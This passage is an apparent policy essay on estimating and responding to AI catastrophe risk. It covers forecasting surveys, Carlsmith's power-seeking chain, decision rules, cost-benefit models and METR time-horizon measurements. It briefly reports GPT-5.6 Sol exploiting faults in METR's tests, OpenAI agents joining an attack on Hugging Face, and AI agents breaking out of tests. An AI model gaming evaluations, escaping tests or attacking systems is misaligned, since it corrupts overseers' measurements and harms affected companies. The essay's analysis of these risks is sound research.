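By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and experts had given it 8.6%.

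Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture. The results therefore don't settle the argument in favor of the more worried group. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of the long-term risks.

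Different expectations about how fast AI will advance don't explain the whole gap either. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so the two groups also disagreed about what such AI would do.

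The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put that chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates rose to 1% and 10%. In that faster scenario, the same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, so they considered AI the main source of that risk. They also gave a roughly one-in-four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

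These forecasts are more useful than a single figure because they show how much depends on the speed of progress. Panels have tended to underestimate that speed. In April and May 2026, the experts predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

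### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Extinction is only one of the harms a government has to consider. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk up to 2030. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

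If governments and companies took no further measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to 12%, and the estimate for AI that pursues the wrong goals fell from about 17% to 9%. No estimate fell below 5%.

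Combining the 18 figures into one would be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but if they all depended on the same cause, the chance could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and warn readers not to infer a high one. They also left "pragmatic" undefined, so each expert imagined a different set of measures. A finance ministry therefore cannot use the fall from 21% to 12% to estimate what any particular measure would achieve.

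The Delphi figures look high beside those of the institute's panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance by 2031 of harm from any AI cause, with a threshold of only 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single category with a threshold of a million deaths. Their scale also includes grave harm to rights and democracy, which explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that each Delphi expert rated only the risks in their own speciality, and people often specialise in what worries them.

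Much of the apparent disagreement between studies disappears once the events are set side by side.

| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
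| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |

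All of these are medians except the Delphi figure, which is a mean, and a few very worried people can raise a mean considerably.

### Breaking the risk into steps

An analyst can estimate the probability of each step that leads to the final outcome, then multiply them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show the effect of lowering or raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

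| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
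| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Few people could say confidently whether the third step should be 30% or 50%. Yet small changes like this, all in the same direction, change the overall estimate by a factor of more than six. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%. Splitting the estimate into steps is useful because people who disagree can find which step they disagree about, then look for evidence on it.

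The estimate also depends on the number of steps in the chain. People who are unsure tend to give probabilities near 50%, and six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6%, while ten multiply to 0.1%. An analyst can make almost any danger look remote by splitting it into enough steps. A chain also describes only one route to the harm, so leaving out other routes understates the total risk. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined chance of 18.5%.

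A less obvious error is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of five safeguards has an 80% chance of failing in the hard world and a 20% chance in the easy world. Multiplying the average for each safeguard, 50%, gives about a 3% chance that all five fail (0.5⁵). The correct answer is about 16%, because all five fail about a third of the time in the hard world (0.8⁵), and that world has a 50% probability. Carlsmith's method avoids this error if people really imagine that the earlier steps have happened, but that is difficult to do five times in a row.

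### Models of particular attacks

For some misuse risks, there is enough data to build a model the way insurers do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattack. For each one, the modellers estimate the damage attackers would do with little or no AI. They also choose indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on hacking tests, and ask experts how those scores would change each factor in the model.

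A simplified version with invented figures shows how the factors combine. If 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim €3 million, the expected annual loss is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × €3 million = €30 million. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to eight and the success rate to 3%. The expected loss rises to €108 million, although no single factor has doubled. Because nobody knows the true values, the modellers give each factor a range. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a spread of possible losses, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

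The spread can still be badly wrong. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current models assume the factors vary independently. They consider this assumption rarely justified. Suppose AI has an even chance of doubling each of four factors. If the factors are independent, there is about a 6% chance that all four double and losses rise sixteenfold. If the same improvement in AI drives all four, so that they either double together or stay the same, the chance is 50%. Assuming independence can therefore understate the chance of the largest losses, which a government most needs to prepare for.

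A Bayesian network can represent such links in a diagram where the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and standard networks cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

Public records of software flaws and attacks also usually omit whether AI was involved. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals adopt AI for everything, no AI-free attacks will be left for comparison. For cyberattacks and fraud, governments can still use these models to identify which step of an attack is cheapest to obstruct. A model of AI takeover would have no data on past losses, so its inputs would be the same expert guesses that surveys collect.

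### Whether such numbers can justify a policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the extinction estimates worse than useless to governments. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. Induction relies on past cases, and there are none of AI causing human extinction. Deduction relies on a trusted theory. For asteroids, scientists can count thousands of small impacts, work out how frequency falls with size, and calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct answer would not show whether people could keep control of the resulting AI.

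That leaves subjective probability, which requires the public to trust a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democracy should not restrict people's freedom on such a basis, and that a good track record would not help. To show why, they imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. G does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecast different events. Under logarithmic scoring, each receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster loses 0.1 points for giving 90% to something that happens, 2.3 points for giving it 10%, and infinitely many for giving it zero.

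F is the better forecaster, but this would hardly show in F's record. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. G scores an average of about 0.0025 points worse than F on those events, so F's lead over all events is 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025 points per forecast. Luck moves a single score by several tenths of a point, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. It would therefore take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell F from G. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

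That number depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, they score identically on 99% of them, most of the luck cancels out, and about 110,000 forecasts are enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. That would be a very large contest, but not an impossible one, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of overestimation undetectable. Their first argument still supports their conclusion about AI, because somebody who had proved excellent at forecasting rare floods and coups would not have shown any skill at forecasting extinction by AI.

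They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to forecast its dangers. Scoring rules may raise the estimates further. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Logarithmic scoring rewards reporting the average, 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. This last argument is weak, because the average is the correct probability for anyone who has to act without knowing which value is right.

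Defenders of forecasting reply that officials will act on some belief about the risk whether or not anybody writes it down, and that other people can examine a number more easily than a word such as "negligible". Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators flatly contradicted one another. The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports forecasting, but the forecasters could watch troops gather at the border, and they learned within weeks whether they were right.

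Numerical estimates are also less clear than their defenders hope, because people disagree about which probabilities count as optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not call even a 0.15% estimate optimistic.

A reader of their essay made the more damaging objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast without a reference class. They answer such complaints by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence about the danger, and people who would be harmed without their consent could invoke it too.

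Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the narrower point that none of these studies provides a secure basis for a policy that makes sense if the chance of extinction is 3% but not if it is 0.3%. The estimates do show that many informed people, including most of the sceptical superforecasters, put the risk above zero, and that they expect it to rise if AI progresses quickly.

Officials can learn more from forecasters by asking how their estimates would change under different decisions. The danger from AI depends on what companies and governments do, but forecasters who give only a probability of doom rarely state what they assume about those choices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends asking forecasters this conditional question and using the answers to build scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate.

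Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of nearer, more measurable effects, because these build up a record that others can check. The 2026 expert panel made several forecasts of this kind. For example, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expected the figure for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Readers can check these forecasts once the FBI publishes its 2026 figure.

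## Deciding how much to prepare when the probability is not trusted

A finance ministry has to decide how much, if anything, to spend on AI risk in next year's budget, even if forecasters still disagree about the probability. Economists and philosophers have several rules for making such choices, and these can lead to different decisions from the same facts.

Suppose a government is choosing among doing little about AI, preparing by hiring inspectors and strengthening essential services, and banning advanced AI. The table gives invented losses in billions of euros, including the benefits people would miss under a ban.

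| Policy | Loss if AI proves manageable | Loss if AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 1,000 |
| Prepare | 10 | 400 |
| Ban | 380 | 380 |

A government that minimizes expected loss multiplies each possible loss by its probability and picks the policy with the lowest total. It does little if the chance of danger is below about 1.6%, imposes a ban if the chance is above about 95%, and prepares if the chance is in between. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 50% could therefore still agree to prepare.

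Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the ban, because 380 is slightly less than 400. Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result a government gets and the best it could have had in the future that occurs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) sums up this approach with the question "what happens if we are wrong?" The largest possible regret is 620 for doing little, 380 for a ban and 20 for preparing, so this rule favours preparing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative.

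### Expected value and the price of a life

The best-known attempt to apply expected value to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It starts with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

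How much of that a country should actually spend depends on what the money can achieve. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the short version of the model is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. If the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

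The full model uses much more favourable assumptions about how well spending reduces risk, with a baseline effectiveness of about 0.275 instead of 0.01. Half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, but spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The danger arrives all at once after ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%. These figures give no weight to people not yet born. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

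Jones finds that a country should spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, because the first dollar would do more good elsewhere. When he ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the minimum for the United States at 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

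But these shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or more than $130,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure the value of life in single years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks, which makes the benefits ten times too large relative to the costs. With both measured in single years, the best baseline share is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. With the same correction, the short formula's 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP spread over the whole decade, or about $56 billion a year for the United States.

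That would still be a large programme, and a simpler calculation supports starting one. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A project that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in three million. The full model assumes that even the first $1 billion would achieve a smaller reduction. Nobody knows whether that assumption is right, but the first projects in a neglected field often do more good than later ones.

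The short formula is still useful for comparing cases, because the correction scales every result by the same factor. The table gives the uncorrected shares of GDP for Jones's 1% and for the estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts.

| Risk | Effectiveness 0.01 | Effectiveness 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
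| 3% | 5% | 0.5% |

The tournament's estimates run to 2100, while Jones considers a risk that arrives within two decades. Using the estimates unadjusted overstates what a country should spend now, unless most of the danger comes early. The two columns show that a tenfold cut in effectiveness matters as much as a tenfold cut in risk. A sceptic who thinks safety work is effective would spend more (0.7%) than a worried expert who thinks it barely works (0.5%).

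Governments have heard much more about the probability of disaster than about the effectiveness of safety research, which they could study more directly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how far this research reduces the risk. In one scenario, researchers must halve the risk almost six times to bring it under a fixed limit. If each halving takes 2.9 months, the work takes at least 17 months. If research is half as productive, reaching the limit takes 34 months, more than the 30 available before a rival might catch up.

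*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more dramatic result, that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even if the risk is at the bottom of the experts' range. No government can remove it completely, so the figure is little help in setting the budget for a real programme.

### Precaution and the people it harms

Maximin appeals to people who don't trust any probability estimate enough to calculate an expected value from it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, risking your life for an extra $50 seems foolish.

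In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines when that intuition should guide regulators, using three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The odds must be unknown, the worst outcome must be intolerable, and the chooser must care little about what they give up by taking the safe option. The gamble for $100 satisfies all three. Advanced AI as a whole satisfies the first two but probably not the third, because people care a great deal about curing cancer and escaping poverty.

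The conditions fit some individual measures much better. Requiring developers to protect their most capable models from theft sacrifices very little, so maximin supports it much more strongly than a ban on the models themselves. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, and warns that eliminating the worst cases can also eliminate "miracles", unlikely outcomes that are extraordinarily good.

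European law allows more precaution. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the European Commission stated in 2000 that cost-benefit analysis alone could not determine whether a precautionary measure was proportionate. The article argues that governments may regulate AI's existential risk before the evidence is conclusive. This gives European officials some legal room to act early but doesn't specify how much precaution to take.

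Precaution can also cost lives. Sunstein points out in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a government that tried to guard against all of them could not take any step, "including no step at all". If a ban delays a new heart drug by five years, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. They are harder to identify than the victims of an accident, and officials are less likely to be blamed for their deaths.

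Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* examined how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. According to Jones's later summary, fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. For example, if AI would increase someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, they would gain expected years of life at any extinction risk below 50%.

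That comparison assumes people must choose between risky AI now and no AI ever. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growth without advanced AI, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting large risks. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% today but would fall to 2% after five years of safety work. The 40-year-old in the example above can expect 72 years (0.9 × 80) if AI goes ahead now and about 78 if it waits, ignoring the small chance of dying in the meantime. A patient with two years to live would choose to go ahead now. Most of the harm from delay falls on the old and the seriously ill, and a government that chooses delay should acknowledge this openly.

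### Keeping options open

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nobody expects the danger to shrink, because people may learn something. Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this argument in 1974 for decisions that are very hard to undo, such as clearing a forest. The value of the information gained by delaying such a decision is now called quasi-option value.

A hypothetical country could hand control of its power grid to an AI system and let its human operators go, but training replacements would take many years. The system would save €40 million in the first five years. After that, there is a 70% chance that it is sound and would save another €100 million, and a 30% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cost €200 million. Adopting it now is worth 40 + (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 200) = €50 million, so the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if five years of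 trials elsewhere would reveal any fault, the country could wait and adopt the system only if it is sound. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 = €70 million, and the €20 million difference is the quasi-option value.

The result depends entirely on the country learning something during the five years. If it learned nothing, adopting the system afterwards would be worth only €10 million, so waiting would be a mistake. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about environmental decisions. It also notes that acting and delaying can both have irreversible effects. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover, but allows warming it can't reverse.

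AI has the same two-sided problem. A company can't recall a model once anyone can download it, and a country may struggle to regain skills it has allowed to disappear. But restrictions can also be hard to undo, because agencies acquire staff and budgets, large firms learn to benefit from rules that keep out small ones, and research teams move abroad. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to avoid whichever step would be hardest to reverse, which is sometimes a new restriction.

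*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument to a whole economy. In its example, a new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot switch back. The estimated chance of disaster falls slowly as years pass without one, to about 16% after five years and about 8% after 20. The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous industries first and spread it to the rest over about 40 years.

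In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, over almost 60 years. A more capable technology brings larger benefits, but they assume it also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes future gains larger, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

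The 40 years should not guide anyone's timetable for AI, because the example's inputs are guesses. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether it uses the technology widely or hardly at all. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher made a similar assumption. This assumption doesn't fit AI very well, because people learn about AI's dangers by using it. For example, OpenAI ran agents and discovered that hundreds of them would join an attack on Hugging Face.

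In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. Wider use reveals things that waiting cannot, but it risks irreversible damage. Some side effects become visible only with time. They prove that a cap on how fast the technology may expand, tightened or loosened as evidence arrives, gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. The proof assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has expanded the technology's use and can enforce the cap. Governments often can't do either for models that a company uses only internally.

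### Looking for measures that survive many futures

Robust decision making starts from a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. They aim for a policy that does acceptably well in almost all of the futures, even if it isn't the best policy for any one of them.

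For example, an emergency plan might rely on AI companies to warn the government about dangerous behaviour. The plan would fail if a company missed the warning signs or had a reason to delay or withhold a report. Officials don't need to know the probability of either failure to see that they should add a second source of information.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends the method for AI and suggests choosing measures by two criteria: value across many possible futures, and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. The second criterion is needed because a measure, like a fire extinguisher, can be worth buying even if it is useless in nearly every future. The paper also recommends that governments repeat the exercise when agreed warning signs appear, because they may otherwise react to whichever risk is getting attention at the time.

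*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* applies similar reasoning to the date at which AI might match people at most kinds of work. Technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it happens soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it happening late. According to the report, many of the useful preparations will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. That possibility is a reason to favour preparations that take months over those that take a decade.

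Decision rules that ignore probabilities still require someone to judge which futures are too far-fetched to consider. Robust decision making has no neutral way to make that judgment or to decide what counts as acceptable. If analysts leave out every future in which AI companies collapse and investment stops, expensive preparations will look better than they should. If they include a future in which AI kills everyone unless the government bans it, minimax regret will favour a ban, however unlikely that future is.

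### Tiny probabilities and public reasons

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with a million years of happiness. However little you believe him, he can raise the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Some arguments about AI have the same form. If a quadrillion people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves a million lives on average, which would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

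Jones's argument doesn't depend on such numbers. Jones counts only people who are already alive, and a 1% risk is far from tiny. In the model, the case for spending also disappears once the risk is low enough. Gardiner, as Sunstein reports, answers that precaution should apply only to credible threats. Officials must then decide which threats are credible, but they can reasonably ask for a causal chain in which people have already observed some of the links. Loss of control, unlike the mugger's promise, now meets that standard, because AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked real companies.

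The objection still holds against individual projects. An advocate can claim that a project has a tiny chance of preventing a serious danger, then multiply that chance by the size of the harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people can defend almost any extra spending on safety this way. Officials should therefore ask for evidence that a project would work, just as they ask for evidence that the danger is real.

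Basing policy on the distant future also raises a democratic objection. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future should be a leading moral priority. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that one prominent longtermist argument would require governments to reduce existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. Democratic governments can't use such an argument to guide policy. But standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, so they don't need the longtermist argument.

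This is a good answer to citizens who care mainly about themselves and their children, because they already accept the same method when a transport department decides whether a safer junction is worth the money. It is a less complete answer to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to the probability used in the calculation. Using a familiar method does not make that probability more reliable, so the most defensible measures are those that would still be worth the money if the probability were much lower.

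### A test for sorting measures

Officials can find out how much a measure depends on the disputed probability by working backwards. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. For a rare disaster, the question is how likely the disaster must be before the measure is worth its cost:

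breakeven probability = (cost − everyday benefits) ÷ (share of the damage prevented × size of the disaster).

Suppose a government considers spending €1 billion on offline backups and manual fallbacks for hospitals and water companies. These would prevent a tenth of the damage from a €500 billion AI disaster, or €50 billion. If that were their only benefit, the spending would break even at a 2% probability of disaster. But they would also save €900 million by protecting against ordinary criminals, storms and faulty software updates, which lowers the breakeven probability to 0.2%.

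Suppose a long halt to AI development would cost €100 billion in lost growth and prevent half of the same disaster. Its breakeven probability would be 40%. For a disaster twenty times as large, it would be only 2%, so people may disagree about a halt because they disagree about how bad the worst case is. They may also disagree about whether a halt would work. If rivals abroad carried on and the halt prevented only a twentieth of the damage, the breakeven probability for the larger disaster would rise from 2% to 20%.

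A no-regret measure does little harm in any plausible future, and its breakeven probability is low enough that even most sceptics would accept it. The table sorts some common proposals on that basis.

| Measure | Result if the danger proves small | Worth doing at |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who can test frontier models | The state buys and supervises ordinary AI more competently | Nearly any credible risk |
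| Backups and manual fallbacks for essential services | Fewer failures from crime, storms and faulty updates | Nearly any credible risk |
| Early detection of disease outbreaks | Faster response to natural epidemics | Nearly any credible risk |
| Costly safety requirements for every new frontier model | Slower products and fewer small competitors, with some protection against misuse | A moderate risk, with evidence that the requirements work |
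| A long halt to frontier development | Patients wait longer for treatments and the economy grows more slowly | A high risk, if rivals cannot evade the halt |

A cheap measure doesn't belong in the top rows if it would do serious harm in even one plausible future. A system for monitoring everyone's use of AI, for example, might cost little and catch some terrorists, but it could also help a future government hold on to power unlawfully. No-regret measures compete with one another for money and the same few experts. A government that can't carry out all of them should start with those that have large everyday benefits or take longest to build.

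Expensive measures often have a cheap first part. Drafting an emergency law, deciding who may use it and rehearsing the decision might cost a few million euros, while using the law could cost billions. Preparing can be worthwhile when the probability of the danger is 0.1%, even if using the law would make sense only at 20%. If the danger never becomes that likely, the government has lost little, provided that the law has strict limits and an expiry date.

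## Comparing the speed of AI with the speed of government

Drafting an emergency law years early makes sense only if a government could not write one in time once the danger appeared. That depends on how far AI advances while officials notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. People who write about the pacing problem mostly assume that governing gets harder as technology speeds up. Anyone can check that assumption for AI, at least roughly, by measuring how fast AI advances and how long governments take to respond.

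### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of computer tasks, and times them. AI agents then try the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

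METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks, on 80% of tasks that take two and a half hours, and on 99% only of tasks that take six minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A benefits office that can tolerate one error in a hundred therefore learns little from the headline figure.

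METR (2026) updated its method and calculated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, a figure usually rounded to seven months. It doubled every 131 days when counting only models released since 2023, and every 89 days when counting only those released since 2024. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of five hours and twenty minutes.

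These figures are uncertain. Changing the set of tasks was enough to shorten METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because the set has too few tasks that the best models fail.

Models that cheat make the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, and 71 hours if the runs with cheating are left out, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours for this last estimate. METR did not consider any of these a sound measurement.

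*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's results and warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

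*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger criticism. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap were constant and the doubling time were four months, the trend could still be right, with messy real work about 20 months behind the tests. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If that continues, doubling times measured on tidy tasks will overstate how fast AI is becoming useful.

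### Is progress speeding up?

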